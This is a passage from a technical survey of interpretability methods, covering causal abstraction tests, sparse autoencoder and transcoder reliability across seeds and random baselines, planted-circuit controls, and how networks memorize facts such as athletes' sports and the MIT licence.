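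*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses interventions to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Roughly, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if each intervention on the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network and the two interventions always give matching results.

### Variables spread over many neurons

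A trained network rarely stores a variable in its own separate set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers couldn't find a group of neurons that represented whether the first pair matched, but they found this variable after rotating the layer's activations, which let them look along new directions that each combine many neurons.

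*Distributed alignment search* is a method for learning such directions. If $b$ and $s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, and $u$ is a direction of length 1, the swap replaces $b$ with

$$b + \big((s - b) \cdot u\big)\,u.$$

This gives the base the source's value along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with $b = (3, 1)$, $s = (1, 5)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The base's value along $u$ is 2.6 and the source's is 4.6, so the swap adds $2u$ to the base. The result is $(4.2, 2.6)$, whose value along $u$ is 4.6. A variable may need several directions, in which case the method swaps the values along all of them at once.

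The method starts from a random direction and adjusts it until the swaps produce the outputs the explanation predicts. A successful swap on the inputs used for fitting is weak evidence, because the direction may work only for those inputs, much as a datapoint feature does.

### Fitting on some inputs and swapping on others

*Intervention transfer* means that a location fitted on some inputs still works on others. To test this, the researcher fits the directions that define the location on one set of inputs, freezes them, and repeats the activation swaps on a second set. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts.

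Papers now commonly keep some separation between the examples used to fit an intervention and those used to test it. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) fits each location in 100 training steps, with four examples per step, and scores it on 100 held-out pairs of sentences. It fits only on examples that the model already gets right, because a model that can't do the task may not have the variable at all. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), which studies grammatical number in models that process text and images, fits all but one of its methods on a training set and scores its interventions on separate held-out examples. The paper also gives its models invented words, but the interventions use only real ones, so they don't test whether a location works for a word the model has just learned.

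Transfer can also help predict whether a model will answer correctly. Huang and colleagues used swaps to separate right answers from wrong ones on altered prompts. They assume that a model that is consistently right must have a systematic method and will keep using it on unseen examples. Their second technique needs no swap and measures how far the new prompt's activations lie from the learned boundary between two values of the variable.

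The choice of held-out inputs matters as much for testing interventions as for testing ordinary predictions. New sentences with familiar words are a weaker test than new words, and an experiment on random networks shows how much weaker.

### How a flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit

Rotating the activations is one way to map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the task.

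For example, in the Boolean task, suppose a layer has a different pattern of activations for each of the 16 inputs but computes nothing resembling "a XOR b". A map can store two patterns for each input, one for "a XOR b is true" and one for "a XOR b is false", or 32 in all. Sixteen of these are the layer's own patterns. For each of the other 16, the map can use any unused pattern that makes the later layers give the output the algorithm requires. Every swap then succeeds, but only because the researcher's map stores the right results.

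The theorem applies only if the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables. Every layer must also be able to lead to every output, and no two inputs may produce the same activations. The bare four-entry table fails the last condition because it turns 12 of the 16 inputs into the same four zeros, so no map can make the swap work on it. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy this condition. They also found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million run through a small trained network.

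They then checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Copying this variable's value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi". The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the most flexible maps were neural networks with up to eight layers.

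With these maps, swaps succeeded almost perfectly in models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also succeeded in partly trained versions of the largest model that had not yet learned the task. Testing on held-out sentences did not expose the problem. The names in those sentences had also appeared in the sentences used for fitting. When Sutter and colleagues fitted and tested the maps on separate sets of names, they could no longer find a working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and a rotation worked reasonably well.

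Fitting to more data can also expose memorization. For a different task, Sutter and colleagues tried to fit an implausible algorithm that copies the first part of the input and then computes the answer in one step. Their flexible map reached over 99% accuracy when they fitted it to 1,000 swaps. When they fitted it to 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55% even on the swaps used for fitting, where guessing would give about 50%. They concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity to store so many cases.

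A map can generalize to new inputs without describing the network. On a task that compares pairs of random vectors, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on new random inputs, even though the networks were untrained. A map that had only stored the training cases couldn't do that. More likely, the activations still contained enough information about the input for the map to learn part of the task, which the network itself had never learned.

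Restricting the map helped when the researchers knew the right answer. They used a task with two equivalent formulas, where each letter says whether a pair of vectors is equal:

$$(P \text{ AND } Q) \text{ OR } (Q \text{ AND } R) \;=\; Q \text{ AND } (P \text{ OR } R)$$

One network was trained to compute the left-hand formula step by step, and another to compute the right-hand one. With a rotation as the map, the correct formula fitted almost perfectly in both networks, while the wrong formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. A swap that did nothing would score 50%. With flexible maps, both formulas fitted both networks almost perfectly.

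### Many explanations of one small network

Even simple maps can leave many candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network is small enough for a computer to list nearly every explanation of it.

One study looked for circuits that give the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 perfect ones. It then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by splitting the neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

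They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and testing possible locations for its variables with swaps. They tried two of the 56 formulas for XOR that could fit in the network:

$$(A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND NOT } (A \text{ AND } B)$$
$$(A \text{ AND NOT } B) \text{ OR } (B \text{ AND NOT } A)$$

Both formulas passed perfectly, with 159 successful placements in total. The second formula just lists the two inputs for which XOR is true, so in this network perfect swaps couldn't distinguish a list of cases from a formula that combines two general conditions. But XOR has only four inputs, so there is little difference between the two here.

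Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce them significantly further. In a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

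Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Several incompatible explanations may all be good enough for someone who wants to predict or control the network. Choosing the simplest one doesn't settle which is right, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. Someone who only wants to know whether the network uses a list doesn't need a unique explanation, as long as the remaining candidates all describe lists or all describe algorithms.

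### Restricting the maps and requiring generalization

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem and keep the permissive definition. In their view, a network carries out an algorithm whenever some map makes the interventions match, because people can use the map to control the network. But they argue that not every true statement of this kind is a good explanation.

They illustrate the difference with a circuit that takes two pairs of inputs and checks whether both pairs match or neither does. The circuit computes the answer in one step from all four inputs. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. A map can still recover the missing variable, "the second pair matches", by checking whether the unused result agrees with the final answer. But to intervene on the first comparison, the researcher has to overwrite the unused result and also replace the function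 that computes the answer, which adds a step the circuit lacked.

Geiger and colleagues think an explanation seems wrong when it relies on a map unrelated to how the system represents things, because people usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ, as opposed to only one pair matching. If she does this by deciding whether each pair matches and then comparing the two answers, she should also manage shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. An explanation that uses a map unrelated to how she thinks gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour maps that follow the system's own representations, and suggest that this partly justifies the usual restriction to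 rotations and other linear maps.

Requiring both a simple map and success on new inputs is a good answer to the objection that the test is empty. The separate sets of names exposed the random language model, and the restriction to rotations separated the two equivalent formulas. Neither requirement is enough alone. Flexible maps generalized to fresh random inputs in untrained networks, so generalization doesn't rule out that the map itself has learned the task. A rotation that fits a few hundred similar sentences may fail on others, so a simple map still needs testing on new kinds of input.

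The reply doesn't settle which restriction to use. Geiger and colleagues say no one has yet found a variable that a large pretrained language model represents only non-linearly, but they cite a small network that stores sequences of symbols this way. Rotations alone would miss a real algorithm in that network. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because results with them followed the model's progress on the task more closely, but they couldn't justify this preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

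The reply also does little about the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues already used simple maps and there are few new inputs to generalize to. On such a task, it may be sensible to conclude that the evidence favours neither formula. For larger tasks, it is reasonable to use the simplest map that works and to hold back whole names, words or formats. The researcher should also report how rival algorithms score under the same map, because a score of 75% is hard to interpret by itself.

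### Removing unused parts in every combination

An interchange intervention tests a variable that someone has already proposed. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to split a language model's weights into subcomponents, tests all the subcomponents together. For each input, a separate trained network predicts which subcomponents the model needs. Removing the others, partly or completely and in any combination, must then have little effect on the output.

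A bad decomposition can pass the easier test of removing all the supposedly unused parts together and checking the output once. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unused, but removing only one shifts the score by 5. A stricter test that also removes parts separately would count both as used.

A list of memorized cases can also pass the weaker test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate part for every training input, each built to give the right output on that input. An extra part, supposedly never used, makes the parts sum to the original weights. For example, a network with a single weight might compute $y = 2x$ and have the training inputs 1, 2 and 3. The decomposition has a part with weight 2 for each input and a remainder of −4, so the total is $2 + 2 + 2 - 4 = 2$. On the input 1,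 the part for that input gives the correct output, 2.

| Parts left in place | Total weight | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The part for input 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The parts for inputs 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The parts for inputs 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| The part for input 1 and the remainder | −2 | −2 |
| All four parts | 2 | 2 |

The network gives the right answer if we remove all the unused parts or none of them. Every other combination in the table fails. The faithful decomposition has one part with weight 2, which the network needs for all three inputs.

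The stricter test also bears on whether explanations of single inputs add up to an explanation of the whole network. Suppose the model needs the set of parts $S_1$ on one passage and $S_2$ on another. If unused parts have little effect in any combination, then keeping both sets should still give about the right output on each passage:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

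Someone could then combine the explanations for many passages into an account of one behaviour, such as closing brackets, and combine accounts of different behaviours into broader ones. In the one-weight example, the explanations for inputs 1 and 2 can't be combined, because together they give a weight of 4.

A language model has too many possible combinations of removals to check them all. Even in this 67-million-parameter model, only about 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use are active at each position in the text, and each of the more than 9,700 others can be kept, removed or partly removed. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore sampled combinations during training. They chose some at random and others with an automated adversary, which repeatedly adjusted the removals to damage the output as much as possible.

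Random partial removals of the unused subcomponents raised the model's prediction loss on held-out text from 2.71 to 2.84, and removing all of them raised it to 2.94. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training, and 2.94 after about 12%, so the explanation leaves out a noticeable part of what the model learned.

The adversary did much more damage when its search ran for more steps. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical.

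| Adversary's steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that ignored the text and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model was therefore doing far worse than this uniform model, even though the adversary had changed only subcomponents that were supposed to be unnecessary. After 20 steps, the altered model's generated text still made some sense.

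### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues consider their decomposition less robust than it should be, but they don't think it should withstand every possible attack. An adversary can combine tiny effects that would normally cancel. Suppose each of 9,700 unused parts shifts a score by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards. Removing all of them leaves the score unchanged, and removing a random half typically shifts it by about 0.05. Removing only those that raise the score lowers it by 4.85. To withstand this attack, the decomposition would have to count thousands of parts as active on every input, and the explanation would no longer be short.

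They accept that these parts affect the output slightly, so leaving them out makes the explanation a little unfaithful, but they think the gain in brevity is usually worth it. To decide how much robustness is enough, they suggest asking which removals people would realistically make when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. A failure that needs a very particular combination of removals may never matter in practice, and even one that does occur may affect only a few inputs.

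This is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but it gives no threshold for judging whether an explanation is a list of memorized cases. The size of the search provides a little evidence. In the one-weight example, keeping one extra part doubles the output, so random removals would expose the problem at once. The language model's decomposition largely withstood random removals, so it is unlikely to be a list of that simple kind. The result doesn't rule out a smaller amount of memorization, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it's unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for people to combine its explanations.

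A better adversarial search would make the numbers more informative. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their own search as primitive and suggest focusing it on the parts that matter for other passages in the same batch. This would test the combinations that people need when they merge explanations, rather than ones that only an adversary would choose.

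## Checking the method on retrained, random and hand-built networks

The tests described so far check one explanation against one network. To test the method itself, researchers run it on a network retrained from a new random start, a random network that has learned nothing, or a hand-built network whose parts they already know.

### Retraining with a new random seed

An SAE's initial random weights depend on a number called the seed. If the network's mechanism determines the features, an SAE trained with a new seed should learn nearly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two 32,768-feature SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

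They paired the features one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and the decoder weights. Two random directions in this layer's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within 0.04 of zero, so chance can't explain such a match.

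The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that detected abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature matched to it in another run had a similarity of 0.10.

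Transcoders have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of them on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, keeping 64 features active per token.

| Features in the dictionary | Shared with a second run | Shared features that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 32 times larger roughly doubled the number of shared features. In the largest dictionary, only about 2% of the features were shared, and they accounted for 14% of all activations.

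The number of shared features also depends on the training recipe. At 262,000 features, the standard recipe gave 21,000 shared features, while one that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature gave 67,000. Most of the 67,000 don't copy neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't establish what they are. In the standard runs, many features had hardly moved from their random starting weights. Features that didn't copy neurons had a median similarity of 0.48 to those weights. Part of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from the random starting weights, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases the overlap.

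### What a returning feature shows

A datapoint feature can reappear in every run. In Olah's absolute-value experiment, the feature for the repeated input $p$ lowered the loss because $p$ was frequent, and $p$ is equally frequent under every seed. The feature also writes in the direction of $p$, so two runs should learn almost the same one. Likewise, a legal notice that occurred often enough in the Pythia text could have produced an entry in all nine SAEs. Researchers have to change the data as well as the seed to expose such entries, for example by removing duplicates.

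Training runs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this is why another group found matching features in neighbouring layers.

A feature that doesn't reappear in another SAE isn't necessarily a memorized case, either. Suppose a network represents a quantity as a position on a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs have a similarity of only 0.5, so no feature counts as shared, although both SAEs describe the same circle.

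Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this on a larger scale. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature's decoder direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries were half the size. The features that almost never reappeared still lay in much the same subspace from run to run, so the SAEs seem to have divided that subspace differently.

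These unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature, because they were active less often, and this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatically written explanations of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, so many unstable features look like narrow entries for fragments of words. If a dictionary has room for only some of the possible entries, it might end up with different ones in each training run. For example, if 10,000 fragments were equally useful as entries and each run included a random 1,000, two runs would share about 100.

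Researchers who retrain the network, and not only the SAE, should align the two networks' activations before comparing them and check that the SAE works on both. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied an SAE fitted to one Pythia 70M network to another trained the same way from a different seed. The SAE reconstructed the second network's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation of the activations, it worked almost as well as it did on the first network. Yet 98% of the features in separately trained SAEs had seemed to match when compared by decoder direction, at a looser threshold of 0.5.

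### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has no learned algorithm to find, so it provides a baseline for a method's scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomized the rest. In a third, they used the weights from before training. They also gave a trained network fresh random noise in place of each token, which removed all information about the text.

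They then trained SAEs on every version. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the feature, then used it to judge whether the words highlighted in other passages were ones that activated the feature. In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest network, which is consistent with earlier work in which such scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones.

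Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may simply preserve structure that is already in the text. Let $z$ list the few items active at one position, such as the current word, and let the columns of $D$ be their directions. The input to a layer is then $x = Dz$, and a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The same items are active as before, but in new directions, so an SAE can recover them even though $W$ has learned nothing. ReLU steps complicate this argument, but in small experiments the random networks often made the data look even sparser.

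Most features in the random networks were tied to one or a few tokens. One feature in layer 20 of the largest network was strongest on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company. In trained networks, later layers had features that were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these also had accurate explanations. Measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens therefore revealed a difference between random and trained networks that was not visible in the explanation scores.

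This is a serious weakness if the scores are meant to detect catalogues, because an entry for a single word or passage is easy to describe. For example, a datapoint feature for a software licence could get a nearly perfect score.

In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relayed replies from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to the system that writes and scores the explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, likewise argue that such scores mix the quality of the explainer with the interpretability of the feature. Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as evidence that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

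### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They froze the decoder at random values in one baseline and the encoder in another. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they let each decoder direction move but kept its similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above.

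One test measured how accurately a single feature could predict a property such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Another test edited feature values. For example, it transferred values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The table gives results for one type of SAE with 160 active features.

| SAE | Variance explained | Prediction from one feature | Editing |
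|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanation scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. In an SAE with tens of thousands of features, some will track any given concept by chance.

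The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction found by training, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a similarity of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. The fully frozen baselines are cleaner controls, although one half of each is still trained.

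The editing scores should also be measured from a baseline of about 0.5. They average whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the one with a frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while its fully trained counterpart scored 0.527, a small gap that reflects the test more than the SAEs.

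Across all models and layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at prediction in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two other metrics in the standard test suite shouldn't be used, and that the remaining ones are noisier than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They didn't test transcoders.

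### Networks whose parts are known

Korznikov and colleagues also measured recovery directly, using artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of, on average, 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

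When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, each of the four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input accurately with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong.

Those activations came from a formula. For a test on language, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their values, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known *value vectors*, one for each active neuron. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, with an explanation score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well.

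They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, again with the correct size and sparsity. For each true value vector, they found the most similar vector in the dictionary, and then averaged the similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. A dictionary of 8,192 evenly spread random directions would average roughly 0.24 in this 256-dimensional space, because with so many directions, one is bound to be fairly close to each true vector.

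The SAE could have represented the layer's output perfectly, so its low score is a real failure. The transcoder had an advantage because it has the same form as the layer, but it still did much better than the SAE when the researchers gave both the wrong sparsity (0.661 against 0.378 with four active features). This may be because a transcoder has to predict the output from the input, which rules out many convenient but false ways of dividing up the output. Even so, an average of 0.709 is far from full recovery. It could mean that most neurons have an excellent match and the rest have none, or that nearly all the matches are mediocre.

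### Planting a memorized case next to a rule

Neither of these tests includes memorized cases that the experimenter put there, so neither can measure how often a method mistakes a rule for a catalogue. A pair of hand-built networks could. Let both compute absolute values, and give one of them an extra neuron that adds

$$\text{ReLU}(2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - 5)$$

to the fourth output. Like Olah's datapoint feature, this neuron is active on $p$ and almost nowhere else, but here it is a real part of the network, a stored exception. A researcher would then train a transcoder on each network, with $p$ making up 5% of the data both times, and look for a narrow feature that is active on $p$.

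| Method | Network without the exception | Network with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No narrow feature | Narrow feature |
| Memorizes frequent inputs | Narrow feature | Narrow feature |
| Suppresses all narrow features | No narrow feature | No narrow feature |

Testing on only one of the networks would let one of the faulty methods pass. Varying how often $p$ occurs would also show how much repetition causes a method to report entries that don't exist.

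### From small planted circuits to language models

A method's failure on a planted circuit is more likely to carry over to other networks than its success. If a method gets the wrong answer when its dictionary has the right size and the features are independent, we have little reason to trust it in harder conditions. But a small circuit can make memorizing too easy, as may have happened in the Boolean network, so a researcher should repeat the test on larger circuits before rejecting the method.

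A method may succeed because the test is simple. TopK recovered nearly every direction when all were equally common, but on Gemma its frozen versions were competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's earlier success came from the simple set-up. The Sparse Transformer is closer to a language model, but its neurons are sparse by design. The same project trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones. Running transcoders on that compressed layer would be a harder test, and the results could be compared with the original neurons.

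Circuits written by hand can be much tidier than learned ones. McCann compared a hand-written design for tracking nested brackets with a small transformer trained on the task. The design needed three attention heads and 15 MLP neurons, while the trained network relied noticeably on six of its eight heads and used all 256 neurons in each layer. Networks compiled from programs are also limited as test cases, because they contain only what the programmer wrote.

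### An order for running the controls

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest control and to use each result to set up the next.

1. Run the method on a small planted network that resembles the claim, such as one with two steps if the explanation has two steps. Use the same type of sparsity penalty as in the real decomposition. If the method invents a table here and still does so on a larger version, change the method first.
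2. Run the chosen scores on a randomized copy of the real network and on frozen dictionaries. Work out what an edit or feature that does nothing would score, and drop any score that can't separate the trained case from these baselines.
3. Retrain the decomposition with a new seed and the same data, then with another seed and the duplicates removed. A feature that returns only while the duplicates are present is probably a datapoint feature. If a feature never returns, check whether its subspace does before discarding it.
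4. Use the features that survive for the tests on new inputs, derivatives and interventions, which can show whether the network computes with them.

The second step can take a lot of computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each SAE, so a full SAE and three frozen baselines, each with three seeds, would take about 144 hours. Someone with less computing time could run the baselines on a single layer and repeat seeds only for the scores the explanation depends on.

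## Deciding when the model itself looks answers up

A test for catalogue explanations must also be able to support them, because some networks do store answers one by one. Such storage is easiest to establish when a task has no rule to learn, and much harder when a network could either follow a rule or remember the answer.

### Which sport an athlete plays

The 2023 athlete study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the open language model Pythia 2.8B. By ablating parts of the model, the team traced the recall of sports to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. These layers could reliably look up the sport from the two tokens of an athlete's name, but the team found no readable steps inside them.

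The team also considered looser kinds of structure, such as each neuron giving weak evidence about the sport that might add up to a reliable answer. But whenever the team refuted one concrete hypothesis, many similar ones remained, often harder to refute.

The task itself is better evidence for lookup than this failed search, since most names reveal little about a person's sport. Still, a simple classifier that sees only a name's last token does better than an uninformed guess, and the model may also use the name's cultural origin. The team calls this kind of task "memorisation with rules of thumb". As with English plurals, a rule handles some cases and the network has to store the rest. The team expects researchers to be able to interpret the rule, but not the lookup of the exceptions.

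Researchers could estimate how much the language model stores by training a separate predictor on half the athletes' names and testing it on the other half. Suppose the predictor gets the sport right for 55% of the new athletes, while the language model gets 95% right. The gap of 40 percentage points probably reflects stored knowledge. A better predictor might narrow the gap, so the estimate depends on how hard someone has tried to find a rule.

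One stored fact can also be enough to answer several questions. A list that includes LeBron James's team, the Lakers, doesn't need a separate entry for his sport, but it still needs an entry for each athlete.

For the stored part, Google DeepMind's team suggests asking why the model gives an answer instead of how. Influence functions could trace an answer back to the training texts it came from by estimating how much each one contributed to the output.

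### How a network can hold a list

Small networks can store whole training examples as features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compress 10,000 input numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two and rebuild the originals. With few training examples, the two-number codes for them formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With many, the network ignored nearly all the input numbers and arranged five of them in a pentagon. In between, neither pattern was clear, and the error on new data rose before it fell.

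Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the available space each training example occupied:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{h}_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the code for example $i$, and $\hat{h}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. For a polygon with $n$ corners, each example scores $2/n$, or 0.4 for a pentagon. A similar formula gives a score for each input number. If the examples score high and the input numbers score low, the network has stored examples. This measurement can support a catalogue explanation without a trained transcoder, but it requires the training data.

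Adam Jermyn, who replicated the work, repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network stored that example alongside four general features and dropped the fifth. A rough calculation explains why. Let $T$ be the number of training examples, $N$ the number of input numbers, and $q$ the chance that any one of them is nonzero. Learning one input number helps on about $Tq$ examples. Memorizing an example that occurs $R$ times gets about $Nq$ numbers right each time, so memorizing is worth more when

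$$R N q > T q, \quad \text{or} \quad R > \frac{T}{N}.$$

In this case $T/N$ is 3, and the example occurred five times, making up less than 0.02% of the data. That is far less than the 5% that led Olah's transcoder to add a datapoint feature. Repetition can therefore create a datapoint feature in the network as well as in the transcoder. To find out whether the network has one, researchers have to test the network itself. The absolute-value network has no special entry for $p$, because its output on $(1, 1, 1)$ follows from its outputs on inputs with a single 1, which would not be true of a network with a stored exception.

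*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that an MLP layer can also store facts perfectly as a literal list, with three neurons for each pair of a subject and an answer. The correct answer gets a score of 4 and every other answer gets a score of 1. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, this takes 13,500 neurons, fewer than the 50,000 in the athlete study. The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them.

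Trained networks probably use something more compact. In one recent project, researchers tried to write weights by hand for a one-layer network that maps random pairs of tokens to random labels, a task that can only be solved by memorizing. They gave each label a set of neurons that partly overlapped with the sets for other labels. For each input, the correct label's neurons all had to be off. At 90% accuracy, the handwritten networks stored about a tenth as many facts as trained networks of the same size. So even when a network has certainly memorized a list, nobody can fully explain how its weights store it.

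Different models may also store the list in different places. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers were important for storing facts in GPT-style models, while early attention layers mattered more in Qwen-based models. A transcoder replaces only MLP layers, so it could miss much of the lookup in a Qwen model.

### A memorized software licence

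Gemma 2 2B can recite the MIT licence, a short legal notice included with a lot of free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell" with near certainty. The researchers who built the Boolean network made two attribution graphs of this prediction, one with a cross-layer transcoder and one with per-layer transcoders.

The cross-layer graph looks like pure lookup. It contains a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both get most of their input directly from features in the first two layers, and those features either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere.

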